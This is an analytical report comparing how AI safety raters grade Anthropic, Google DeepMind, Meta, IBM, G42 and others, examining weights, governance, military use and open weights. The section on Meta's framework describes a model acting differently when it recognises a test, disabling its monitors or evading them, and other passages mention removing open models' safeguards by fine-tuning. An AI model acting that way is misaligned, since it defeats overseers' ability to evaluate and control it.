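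The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and three winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known mathematics prize. They do not all want AI development to slow down. Guillaume Verdon founded the "e/acc" movement, whose supporters want AI built as fast as possible, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, a company that promotes openly shared models. In a statement that Constantin quotes, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said that the coalition's members disagree on almost everything but all see the danger of a company convinced that its own dominance serves the greater good.

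The overlap with FLI is more surprising. Its chair Max Tegmark, its president Anthony Aguirre and its head of government affairs Jason Van Beek all signed the statement. So did David Krueger, one of the seven experts who graded the companies in July. The other six are not listed on the statement's website. Krueger's grades for Anthropic are confidential. The Center for AI Safety also curates some of the benchmarks that FLI uses to grade current harms, a domain in which Anthropic ranks first.

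### Military work

In 2026, FLI added an indicator on military use to the current harms domain. It covers how far a company supplies or develops AI for defence, and the policies, transparency and safeguards that govern this work. According to FLI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military applications between 2024 and 2026, and xAI and Mistral also pursue defence partnerships. "Boy oh boy has that changed," Tegmark said of the old bans in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

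Anthropic moved into national security work early, and it is the only company for which the reviewers explicitly weighed such work. They criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed around 120 children. They also credited the company for firm limits on uses such as domestic surveillance.

This attention to one company makes the indicator a poor guide to how developers compare on military work. xAI, for instance, has committed to military deployment "without ideological constraints". It got an F for current harms, but the reviewers' stated criticism was about sexualised images, some of minors, made with its Grok model.

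Anthropic kept first place despite the criticism, and even losing a full letter grade on current harms would have lowered its total by only 0.17. But if the reviewers had given it an F for the whole domain because of the reported link to Minab, its total would have fallen to about 2.2, just below OpenAI's 2.28. Whether one such event should outweigh good benchmark results is a value judgment that FLI leaves to each reviewer.

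### Anthropic's answers

Anthropic can cite a military contract it gave up. According to FLI, the company refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. When reporters pressed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the school strike, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision.

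That answer is consistent with Anthropic's stated limits, but it shows how little those limits cover. Anthropic can require that a human decide and still not know whether its model gave that human bad information, and Amodei's admission suggests that the company could not easily find out.

Anthropic defended its wider safety record in September 2026, after researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused it of "gambling with our lives". In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson claimed the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and cited its tests for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and biology. The spokesperson also said it had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks". Soares reports that when Amodei was asked on television that month whether AI could kill all humans, he shifted to arguing that Coxon's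 concerns were not primarily about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed that account almost immediately.

Anthropic has endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced AI, as have OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind. FLI notes that these endorsements depend on several well-funded developers in the United States and China stopping at the same time on verifiable terms. None of the companies has offered to stop first or defined what would trigger a pause.

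### Best of the group, or good enough

"Some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" is a comparison with other developers, and the rankings largely support it. The signatories reject the company's conduct by a standard that does not depend on what its rivals do, so both sides could be right. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company can be the best of the available alternatives and still be inadequate.

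FLI's own index contains both judgments, though the ranking alone shows only the first. Its reviewers grade against absolute standards, and Anthropic's C+ puts it among companies that FLI considers far from adequate. Several reviewers also made the statement's main criticism, describing Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement, risking an irreversible loss of control". Tegmark likewise said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff" in the press release for an index that Anthropic led.

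Averaging also limits how much the criticism can lower Anthropic's score. Its D+ for existential safety is one of six grades, and with an F there, its total would have stayed above 2.3 and it would still have ranked first. Critics who fear losing control of AI treat racing towards that outcome more like a disqualification, which no whistleblowing policy can offset. They therefore disagree with the rankings mainly about values, in particular what standard a company must meet.

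It also depends on whether the world is safer with Anthropic in the race, a factual question that the rankings do not address. None of FLI's 37 indicators measures how much a company speeds up its competitors. Mowshowitz thinks opinions of Anthropic depend partly on how hard it is to make AI safe. If that mainly takes competence and concern for the future, a company like Anthropic might manage it. If it takes much more than that, the outlook is grim whichever developer leads.

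The charge about lobbying looks more like a disagreement about evidence. In July, FLI found that public messaging at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from their commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It did not list Anthropic, which the Center for AI Safety accuses of much the same thing. Timing may explain some of the difference, since FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. In October, Mowshowitz discussed a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden so much state law that he doubted it was better than passing nothing.

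## Google DeepMind: second, third or fifth

Google DeepMind's rank varies from rater to rater, while Anthropic's hardly changes. AI Lab Watch put Google DeepMind second in 2025, ahead of OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) ranks it third, and SaferAI ranks it fifth, behind Meta and G42. The Transparency Index scores the parent company, Google, and also places it ahead of OpenAI. Most of the spread comes from what each rater chose to read, although SaferAI's explanation of its result is only partly right.

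### Second place, for research and planning

In July 2025 Stein-Perlman gave Google DeepMind 21% and OpenAI 17%. The last column below shows the difference between their scores in each category, multiplied by the category's weight, so a positive number favours Google DeepMind.

| Category | Weight | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 29% | 32% | -0.81 |
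| Preventing scheming | 21% | 8% | 2% | +1.26 |
| Safety research | 14% | 56% | 37% | +2.66 |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 4% | 5% | -0.12 |
| Extreme security | 12% | 5% | 0% | +0.60 |
| Sharing risk information | 8% | 13% | 32% | -1.52 |
| Planning | 6% | 26% | 0% | +1.56 |

The effects add up to 3.63 points, and safety research contributes the most. Companies score in that category by publishing research on extreme risks and by giving outside researchers mentoring and deep access to models. Planning means preparing in case dangerous capabilities arrive soon and safety turns out to be hard. Google DeepMind has published a plan for this, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind* lists the plan along with the company's teams working on interpretability, oversight and loss of control.

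OpenAI scored zero for planning, but planning has the smallest weight of the seven categories. Google DeepMind would still be ahead of OpenAI if planning were removed. If safety research were removed too, OpenAI would be ahead by 0.6 points.

Stein-Perlman calls the weights "largely judgment calls", but Google DeepMind would still lead OpenAI, by 20% to 15%, if all seven categories counted equally. Its weighted lead shrank over the summer. In Stein-Perlman's last version, OpenAI's scores for risk assessment and misuse had risen, and Google DeepMind's research score had fallen to 52%. These changes narrowed the gap to about two points, assuming the weights and the scores for planning and information sharing stayed the same.

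### Third place, with no clear power to halt

OpenAI was second and Google DeepMind third in FLI's July 2025 edition, and the order has not changed since. The gap was 0.34 points then and 0.27 in July 2026. In the latest edition, the two companies have the same grade for risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. OpenAI's grade is one step higher for safety frameworks, existential safety and governance (a C+ against a C, for example), and Google DeepMind does not have the higher grade in any domain.

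In 2025, FLI's ranking differed from AI Lab Watch's partly because FLI graded current harms. Its reviewers gave OpenAI a B in that domain and Google DeepMind a C+, which accounted for about a third of OpenAI's lead. AI Lab Watch had no such category because its author was concerned with extreme risks. This disagreement over criteria came from different values. Current harms cannot explain the 2026 result, since both companies now have a C in that domain.

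The existential safety grades are harder to explain. This domain covers strategy, internal monitoring, technical research and support for outside researchers, which are similar to the areas where AI Lab Watch had Google DeepMind well ahead. Yet in July 2026 FLI's reviewers gave OpenAI a D+ and Google DeepMind a D. FLI mentions OpenAI's call for global governance institutions and Google DeepMind's commitments on monitoring as constructive efforts. The reviewers may have given OpenAI's call more weight, or a year of new evidence may account for the difference. A one-step change in one domain moves the total by only 0.05 points.

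FLI's most specific complaint about Google DeepMind is that it remains unclear which internal body can halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025) quotes a passage from Google DeepMind's framework that helps to explain the complaint. When a model reaches an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" approve the response. The framework lists three councils as examples, joined by "and/or", so an outsider cannot tell which council must approve the response or whether one council's refusal would be final.

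OpenAI has a single Safety Advisory Group, which reports to the company's leaders and a board committee. FLI objects to that arrangement too, because the leaders can override the group. But outsiders can at least see who gives the advice and who can ignore it. FLI wants Google DeepMind to settle who decides, appoint an executive risk officer and submit to an independent audit.

### Ahead of OpenAI on disclosure

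Google has 41 points in the 2025 Transparency Index and OpenAI has 35. The drops that Wan and colleagues report imply that OpenAI led by 49 to 47 in May 2024. OpenAI has since lost 14 points and Google has lost 6. Both companies wrote their own reports for the latest edition, so participation alone does not explain Google's lead.

Google's lead over OpenAI comes from indicators outside safety. On the 17 indicators that concern risks and safeguards, OpenAI leads by 12 points to 6. Google must therefore have 35 points to OpenAI's 23 on the other 83 indicators, which cover such things as training data, computing power, distribution and customers. Wan and colleagues also found that Google's pattern of disclosure resembles Amazon's, while OpenAI's resembles Anthropic's.

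One member of the index's team, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues state that they had finalised every score before then and that Klyman took no part in the project afterwards.

### SaferAI's explanation for fifth place

SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME in July 2025 that Google scored comparatively low, despite some good safety research, because its policies contain few solid commitments. Campos also called the release of the Gemini 2.5 model without safety information an "egregious failure". A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the reports by SaferAI and FLI left out some of the company's safety work. That is certainly true of SaferAI's report, but it is a weaker answer to FLI, whose reviewers considered research, model cards and company survey answers and still placed Google DeepMind behind OpenAI.

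Stelling and colleagues say they rank Meta above Google DeepMind partly because their study focuses on frameworks. They add that Meta makes more explicit commitments to risk modelling (working out how a model could lead to harm) and more detailed ones to monitoring after release. They write that Google DeepMind relies more on discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

SaferAI's ratings suggest that Google ranks lower when only frameworks are assessed. Google was second in the broader first edition of October 2024, according to TIME, but finished behind both OpenAI and Meta once SaferAI rated only frameworks. The comparison is imperfect because SaferAI also made its method more detailed and the companies' policies changed.

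AI Lab Watch's scores are consistent with this. In July 2025 Google DeepMind led Meta by 16 points, about 11 of which came from risk assessment and safety research. Most of those 11 points were for tests Google DeepMind had run and papers it had published, neither of which SaferAI counts.

However, a rater who reads only the frameworks need not put Meta ahead. FLI's reviewers had SaferAI's indicators when they graded this domain in July 2026, and they preferred Google DeepMind's framework to Meta's. Some of the disagreement is therefore about how to judge the same document.

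The more detailed reasons are less well supported. Meta does score 41% on risk modelling, and Google DeepMind at most 29%. But Stelling and colleagues also found that Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four risk areas they suggest: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and AI that speeds up AI research. This makes up for nearly all of the gap, leaving Meta one point ahead on risk identification as a whole. Monitoring after release belongs to risk treatment, where Google DeepMind leads Meta by seven points.

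The phrase "may be updated if deemed necessary" is an even odder example. It comes from a sentence about revising safeguards after a model is in use. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 75% for that sentence, the highest mark of any company on the criterion, while Meta got 50%.

They also did not consistently score Google DeepMind below its rivals for tentative wording. On defining safeguards against misuse, Google DeepMind lists measures it "may include" and OpenAI lists "potential safeguards" without committing to them. Both got 50%, the joint highest score.

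### One criterion and one point

Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind comes from risk analysis, where it is six points ahead, and governance, where it is four ahead. The biggest difference in risk analysis is over whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 75% for describing, area by area, the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, and gave Google DeepMind 10%. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the term, and it declines to set any acceptable level for misalignment risk because it regards those thresholds as exploratory.

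This criterion makes up about 2.3% of SaferAI's total score under the July 2025 weights given in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). SaferAI says it keeps its method fixed between updates. Raising Google DeepMind's score on the criterion from 10% to Meta's 75% would add 1.5 points to its total, enough to overtake Meta. The company could gain those points by writing a few sentences that define severe harm in each risk area, without changing how it tests or protects its models.

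The criterion still matters, because outsiders cannot tell when a company has exceeded its own limit if it never says how much risk is too much. But a few added sentences could close the one-point gap, so the gap is poor evidence that Meta manages risk better.

### Governance alone, treatment alone

The table gives the three companies' March 2026 scores in each of SaferAI's categories, and Google DeepMind's place among all twelve.

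| Category | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Google DeepMind's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 32% | 22% | 23% | 4th (tied) |
| Risk analysis | 28% | 21% | 27% | 3rd (tied) |
| Risk treatment | 38% | 27% | 20% | 4th |
| Governance | 35% | 11% | 15% | 10th |
| Overall | 33% | 20% | 21% | 5th |

Google DeepMind ranks below Meta on governance but above it on risk treatment, and OpenAI ranks above both companies in each category. Raising the weight of risk treatment from 25% to 35%, and splitting the remaining weight equally among the other categories, would put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta overall.

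SaferAI scores OpenAI above the other two in all four categories, so no change in the categories' weights could put Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI, as AI Lab Watch does. AI Lab Watch could put OpenAI ahead by giving enough extra weight to risk assessment, misuse and information sharing, where OpenAI scores higher than Google DeepMind.

Google DeepMind ranks fifth because of its governance score. If governance were excluded, Google DeepMind and Meta would tie at 23%, ahead of G42 at 20%. Stelling and colleagues found no executive risk officer or management risk committee in Google DeepMind's framework, and only a passing reference to outside review. OpenAI scored 90% for its advisory group and 90% for its board committee, since the board can reverse management's decisions.

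FLI describes much the same weakness, but it takes its evidence on frameworks from SaferAI, so the two findings are not independent. Google DeepMind may also have more governance than its framework describes. It presents the framework as a complement to Google's existing responsibility practices, and SaferAI gives no credit for practices described elsewhere. However, FLI searched more broadly and still did not find a body with clear authority to stop a release.

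Small differences in governance scores are also unstable. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) reproduces SaferAI's scores from July 2025, in which Google DeepMind had 16% and Meta 15%. By March 2026, Google DeepMind had dropped to 11%, while Meta still had 15%. OpenAI was at least 20 points ahead of both each time.

### The Berkeley assessment

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley made another comparison that might have helped to settle the order. They assessed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta against high-priority risk-management practices for general-purpose AI. The practices probably come from Berkeley's own guide, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025).

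The assessment found "varying levels of alignment" with those practices and called for better documentation and controls in areas such as risk assessment and management after release, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). eWeek reports no scores or ranking for the four companies, so its account gives no basis for placing either OpenAI or Google DeepMind second, or for deciding whether Meta belongs ahead of either.

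## Meta: first for transparency, failed for safety

Few companies have moved as far in these rankings as Meta. In October 2023 it ranked first of ten companies in the Transparency Index, and fourteen months later FLI gave it an F for safety. Since then its transparency score has roughly halved and its safety grade has risen slightly.

| Date | Rater | Meta's score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Transparency Index | 54 | 1st of 10 |
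| May 2024 | Transparency Index | 60 | – |
| December 2024 | FLI | F | – |
| July 2025 | AI Lab Watch | 5% | 4th of 7 |
| December 2025 | FLI | D (1.10) | 6th of 8 |
| December 2025 | Transparency Index | 31 | 9th of 13 |
| March 2026 | SaferAI | 21% | 4th of 12 |
| July 2026 | FLI | D+ (1.32) | 4th of 9 |

All three safety raters rank Meta fourth in their last row of the table, but they disagree about how it compares with Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch gave Meta about a quarter of Google DeepMind's score, FLI gives it about two thirds, and SaferAI puts it one point ahead.

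Meta's decision to publish open-weight models explains its 2023 scores fairly well, but it explains much less of what came later. Anyone can download, run and modify these models, which one rater might see as openness and another as recklessness.

### How Meta lost its lead on transparency

The 2023 Transparency Index ranked Meta first, with a score of 54 for Llama 2, an open-weight model. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) called that score "unimpressive". The index measures disclosure rather than good conduct, and in the same month the Leverhulme review ranked Meta last of six companies on safety.

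Open weights probably helped Meta in that first edition. Wan and colleagues recall that the companies with open flagship models (Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI) generally scored higher, often because they disclosed more about the data, labour and computing power used to build their models.

Meta's score rose six points in 2024, when the team began asking companies to write their own reports. But the average rose from 37 to 58 as companies disclosed things they had never published before, so Meta's lead over the average shrank from 17 points to 2. In 2025 Meta's score fell to almost 10 points below the average. These comparisons are rough because the set of companies changed each time.

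Meta's drop from 60 to 31 partly reflects the new questions in the 2025 edition, but the average score fell by only about 17 points. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) points to Llama 4, an open-weight model for which Meta released no technical report. A lack of contact with the index team doesn't explain the low score, because Meta wrote its own report for the index, while Anthropic did not and scored 15 points higher.

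### Open weights and open practices

Stanford HAI calls a model open if its weights are public, and a company transparent if it discloses significant information about its practices. Anyone who downloads a model can see its size and structure, but not where the training data came from, how the company assessed the risks or who uses the model.

On average, open developers are still more transparent. The five with open flagship models average 50 points in the 2025 index, and the other eight average 35. But Wan and colleagues found that the five split into two groups. IBM and AI21 Labs average 81, and IBM's score is the highest in the index's history. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30. The median for the open developers is 32, below the closed developers' 37.

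The type of customer a company serves seems to matter more to its score than whether it publishes weights. Wan and colleagues class IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon as focused on business customers. The table below splits all 13 companies by customer focus and by whether they publish weights, and gives each group's average score, calculated from the index's totals.

| | Open flagship model | Closed flagship model |
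|---|---|---|
| Focused on business customers | 81 (IBM, AI21 Labs) | 56 (Writer, Amazon) |
| Other developers | 30 (DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba) | 28 (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Midjourney, xAI) |

Among the other developers, the open ones lead by only two points. These groups are very small, so the exact figures mean little, but they give no reason to expect a company like Meta to be transparent just because it publishes its models' weights. Business customers may ask for more documentation before they buy.

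### What open weights cost Meta with the safety raters

Open weights help a developer on one of FLI's nine indicators for current harms and hurt it on another. The one where they hurt concerns fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a new purpose. When customers fine-tune a model on the developer's servers, the developer can keep its safety filters running. But someone who has the weights can train the safeguards away, unless the developer has made them resistant to tampering. FLI found no such resistance in Llama 4.

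On the other indicator, which concerns privacy, FLI gives companies credit for letting users host a powerful model themselves. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator. The July 2026 grades suggest that neither mattered much. Z.ai, which had released its flagship's weights without tamper-resistant safeguards, got a C- for current harms, while Meta, which had kept its flagship closed, got a D-.

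Publishing weights is a clear handicap in two of AI Lab Watch's categories: preventing misuse and security against the most capable hackers. A company cannot monitor people who run its model on their own machines, and it has nothing left to protect from theft once the weights are public. But the other companies did so badly in these categories that the handicap could put Meta only slightly behind them. Even Google DeepMind scored 5% or less in both, so zeros for Meta would account for only about one of the 16 points between the two companies.

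SaferAI's method hardly distinguishes open from closed models. Stelling and colleagues look for measures such as security against theft, filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and monitoring of how people use it, all of which depend on the developer keeping control of the model. But a company can earn credit for describing such measures and later publish a model to which they no longer apply. SaferAI also based Meta's 21% score, one point above Google DeepMind's, on a policy that Meta replaced in April 2026, a month after the scores came out.

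The 2023 Leverhulme review remains the clearest case of a rater lowering Meta's marks because of its openness. In FLI's latest index, Meta trails Google DeepMind most on information sharing, the domain closest to transparency, where Meta once led. Meta received a D+ in that domain and Google DeepMind a B-. Meta discloses neither its system prompts nor a specification of how its models should behave.

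The gap on current harms is nearly as large, and the reviewers' stated complaints there were about children. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children. Court filings in the state's case also alleged that Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to romantic and sexual chatbots despite staff warnings, which Meta called a selective reading of documents. Before the trial, Meta asked the judge to bar any mention of AI chatbots, so it is unclear whether, or how much, the verdict concerns AI. A rater interested only in catastrophic risk would leave all of this out.

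### What lifted Meta in 2026

Meta rose from sixth to fourth in FLI's index between December 2025 and July 2026. It would have come fourth even if its score had stayed at December's 1.10, because every company below it in July scored 0.88 or less.

Meta's overall score rose from 1.10 to 1.32, which is 0.02 points above the line between a D and a D+. Its grade for safety frameworks rose from a D+ to a C-, which would account for about 0.07 of the 0.22-point gain. Each letter grade covers a range of scores, so the actual contribution could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half of the gain.

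Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers more than its predecessor, adding loss of control to the existing sections on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological weapons. Meta concentrates on two ways control could fail. It might lose the ability to evaluate models before deploying them, for example because a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. It might also lose the ability to monitor them in use, because a model disables its monitors or learns to evade them. Meta also promises a safety report for every frontier release, open or closed, and a public specification of intended behaviour.

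FLI's reviewers praised the "strong threat modeling" in Meta's framework and counted its provisions on loss of control among the industry's constructive efforts, but they still gave Meta an F for existential safety. They also objected that Meta does not disclose its thresholds, gives its board no power over deployment decisions and narrows the range of risks it considers. Meta's rules for including a risk support the last objection, because they require a catastrophe to be immediate or impossible to remedy and leave harms that build up gradually to other company processes.

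The reviewers gave Meta some credit for testing as well. They noted that it had run more internal and external evaluations, though none on manipulation, and that its rewards for finding flaws now cover catastrophic risks. Meta released its main new model, Muse Spark, in April. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes testing the model before and after adding safeguards, against thousands of scenarios designed to expose weaknesses. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* concludes that the remaining risk was acceptable for use in the Meta AI assistant.

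One of the tests Meta used, PropensityBench, came from outside the company. Academics and the firm Scale AI developed it together, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*. But Meta ran the test itself, and the company's D+ for risk assessment is a full letter grade below the top three's C+.

Meta also changed how it released its flagship model. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse Spark was closed at launch, so FLI recorded its weights as protected. This change probably did little for Meta's grade. FLI quotes no reviewer praising it, and it falls under current harms, Meta's second-worst domain. Even if closed weights were all that kept Meta from an F in that domain, they would have added only about 0.12 points to its total. The new framework and the extra testing are likelier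 reasons for the better score.

### Closed in April, partly open in October

When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it had not decided whether to publish the weights, but Constantin reported that it still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2.

On 12 October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the company's most capable models yet, available to customers through Meta's servers and coding product. Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, called the launch a major milestone. Three days later, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model that anyone can download, apparently the promised version 1.2.

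Much like OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, Meta now keeps its best model closed and publishes the weights of a less capable one. FLI's fine-tuning indicator mainly concerns flagship models, so if FLI treats Muse Wonder as Meta's flagship in its next index, it could again record the company's frontier weights as protected, whatever people do with Muse Spark Open.

### The argument over releasing weights

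Meta argues that open release should improve the science of evaluating risk, because it lets the wider community inspect a model and assess its capabilities independently. FLI's evidence offers some support for this. Its reviewers received safety benchmark results from four outside sources, and each source had scores for every company's model except Meta's Muse Spark. FLI does not explain the gap. Outsiders can test closed models, as they did Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but only if the company gives them access. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, outsiders could have tested it without Meta's cooperation.

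Open release also spreads control over the technology. Meta defends "the freedom to run advanced models wherever, including at home", and says that Muse Spark Open runs on two high-end desktop computers. Users can keep their data on their own machines, and nobody can withdraw the model from them, whereas access to a closed model can be cut off. FLI recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release.

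Critics object to this because neither the developer nor a government can recall the copies if a dangerous flaw comes to light after release. FLI warns that malicious users can remove or override the safety mechanisms and create uncensored versions. They can do this in private, where no company is watching for abuse.

Meta's own documents strengthen this objection. In July, Meta (2026) reported that Muse Spark 1.1 reached Meta's "high risk" threshold before safeguards. Under Meta's framework, that means the model could substantially contribute to a catastrophic outcome such as a large-scale cyberattack or the spread of biological weapons. Meta released the model because several layers of safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". But some of the protections Meta described for Muse Spark in April, such as product guardrails and automated monitoring of live traffic, exist only where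 Meta runs the model.

Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training to make up for this, but fine-tuning can undo that training, and the launch post recommends a tool for fine-tuning the model. Meta says the model met the framework's thresholds for release and showed strong safeguards. Meta does not say in the post how risky the model was before those safeguards, or how it behaved after attempts to train them away. It refers readers to a model card for detailed results and promises the full evaluation report later.

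A defender could answer that one more open model adds little danger when others are already available. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have all released the weights of their flagships, and an attacker could use those instead. This argument works best for a model that is no more capable than its open rivals. It would be weaker for Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called better than any current Chinese model, according to Constantin. The argument also fits poorly with Meta's framework, which for cyberattacks compares a model with what attackers could do without any frontier AI, so a rival's release does not make Meta's model any safer by that test.

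Meta also thinks loss of control may be about as likely with any kind of deployment, including use inside the company. If so, people who mainly fear an AI system escaping human control have less reason to single out open models. But even if a failure is equally likely, it is harder to contain with an open model, because the company can shut down a model on its own servers but not thousands of copies elsewhere.

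Constantin explains that the EU's AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some obligations, unless it classes them as posing systemic risk. Muse Spark Open might not qualify as open source in any case, because Meta's licence limits commercial use.

Independent testers could gather evidence on part of this dispute by trying to remove Muse Spark Open's safeguards and measuring how much the altered model helps with an attack. The case against this release would be much weaker if the model helped very little, but Meta would have trouble explaining why it had judged the release safe if the model helped a lot.

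The rest is about values. Someone who fears that a few companies or governments will control AI may accept some extra misuse to prevent that, while someone who mostly fears engineered pandemics may not. FLI lists concentration of power among the harms its benchmarks don't measure, but companies earn no credit for reducing it under any of FLI's 37 indicators.

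## IBM, G42 and Mistral: ranks that depend on the criteria

IBM ranks first in the Transparency Index and G42 ranks third in SaferAI's table, but each is missing from the other three rankings, so no other rater has checked either result. Mistral appears in two rankings, does badly in both, and rejects the criteria one of them used to grade it.

### What IBM discloses

IBM scored 95 in the 2025 Transparency Index, far ahead of Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Wan and colleagues scored it on Granite 3.3, a text-only open-weight model. IBM earned all 34 points for the resources that go into a model, 28 of the 30 for the model itself and 33 of the 36 for its use. No company earned the two model points that IBM missed. One is for measuring how much the training data overlaps with the model's capability tests, and the other is for letting outsiders repeat the company's safeguard tests.

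IBM earned six points that no other company did. It is the only company that names the sources of its licensed data, releases code for training and running the model, and publishes a risk evaluation that outsiders can reproduce. The other three points come from a group of four indicators on training data, which cover its languages, its subject matter, whether a third party can inspect it, and whether outsiders could recreate it. The company Writer satisfies one of the four, and only IBM satisfies the other three.

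IBM also estimates that its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost $10 million to build, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final pre-training run. Writer is the only other developer that gives a comparable figure.

A company can also earn a point on the index by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the party that holds it, so a point does not always mean that the public has learned the answer. IBM and Writer report that they know little about how heavily their customers use the models, or for what, so some of their points for usage may come from these statements.

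### Why business suppliers score well

A firm that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks. Wan and colleagues suggest that these firms therefore want to know about the training data, the risk tests and the available safeguards, while ordinary chatbot users can do little with these details. IBM's marketing appeals to such customers by contrasting Granite with models trained on pirated data. Developers facing copyright lawsuits have a reason to say less about their data, and those spending heavily on computing power may want to hide their plans from competitors.

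The way companies entered the index also makes this group look better, because the index includes no business-focused company that was unwilling to take part. All four business-focused companies volunteered to write their own reports, and none of the six companies that the team scored without their help was business-focused. One company that declined to take part argued that this type of transparency was not appropriate for firms that sell to businesses.

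Volunteering cannot explain the whole gap, because among the seven companies that wrote their own reports, the four business-focused ones average 68 points, while Google, OpenAI and Meta average 36. But selling to businesses does not guarantee openness. In 2023, AI21 Labs scored 25 and Amazon 12, well below that year's average, although both presumably had much the same kind of customer then. Wan and colleagues conclude that scores mostly reflect how much priority a company gives to transparency.

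### Openness about a modest model

IBM leads Anthropic by 49 points, 31 of which are for data, labour, computing power and other resources. IBM also leads on the 17 indicators about risks, safeguards and monitoring, with 16 points to OpenAI's 12 and Anthropic's 11. But developers earn those points by disclosing information, not by having low risk or strong safeguards.

The most extreme risks depend on what a model can do. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for them without human guidance. A $10 million model with 8 billion parameters is very unlikely to be able to do anything similar. Even if a developer discloses everything about such a model, outsiders learn little about how the developer would handle a dangerous one.

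Disclosure is probably less risky for IBM too, because a company whose model cannot help much with a biological weapon can publish its test questions without worrying that they will guide an attacker. Wan and colleagues also found that developers reveal least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most. The index is therefore most informative about models that matter less for catastrophic risk.

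IBM's score still undermines some excuses that larger developers could make for their missing points. They could not blame confidential contracts for most of those points, because the index generally gives credit when a company explains that a contract forbids disclosure. But the score is no substitute for a safety framework, and METR's list of twelve published frameworks does not include one from IBM.

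### G42's promises on governance

G42 scores 24% in SaferAI's ranking, three points above Meta and four above Google DeepMind. It scores 17% for identifying risks, 18% for analysing them, 24% for treating them and 38% for governance. Only Anthropic scores higher on governance, and without that category G42 would rank below both Meta and Google DeepMind.

Stelling and colleagues gave G42 90% on three governance criteria:

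| Criterion | G42's commitment | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Management risk committee | A Frontier AI Governance Board with four members, including the general counsel and the head of technology risk | Meta 25%, the rest 0% |
| External audit | A yearly outside audit of compliance with the framework | Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50%, the rest 25% or less |
| Sharing information | Threat intelligence for industry partners, and more detailed information for the UAE government | Anthropic 90%, Amazon 75%, the rest 50% or less |

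G42 also promises to send its board and executives detailed results of its capability tests at least every six months. On the criteria that don't concern governance, it has the highest mark for stating how secure a model must be at each level of capability. At one level, G42 requires enough security that even a state-sponsored group would be highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights.

These commitments are unusually specific, but a compliance audit can show only whether G42 followed its own rules, not whether the rules would prevent harm. G42 also defines safeguards against misuse in detail for its first three capability levels but not for the fourth.

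### The rater that helped to write the framework

Stelling and colleagues disclose in a footnote that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, but they do not specify what it contributed. In its own announcement, G42 credits SaferAI and METR with insights that "helped shape the governance and risk mitigation strategies". SaferAI therefore advised on governance, the category that lifts G42 to third place.

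SaferAI's advice to its client could raise the client's score even if the scorers are fair. SaferAI's criteria come from a risk management framework that its founder, Siméon Campos, and colleagues published in 2025, so a company that takes its advice is likely to write the kind of document that SaferAI rewards. Another company could manage risk equally well and lose points because it organised the work differently.

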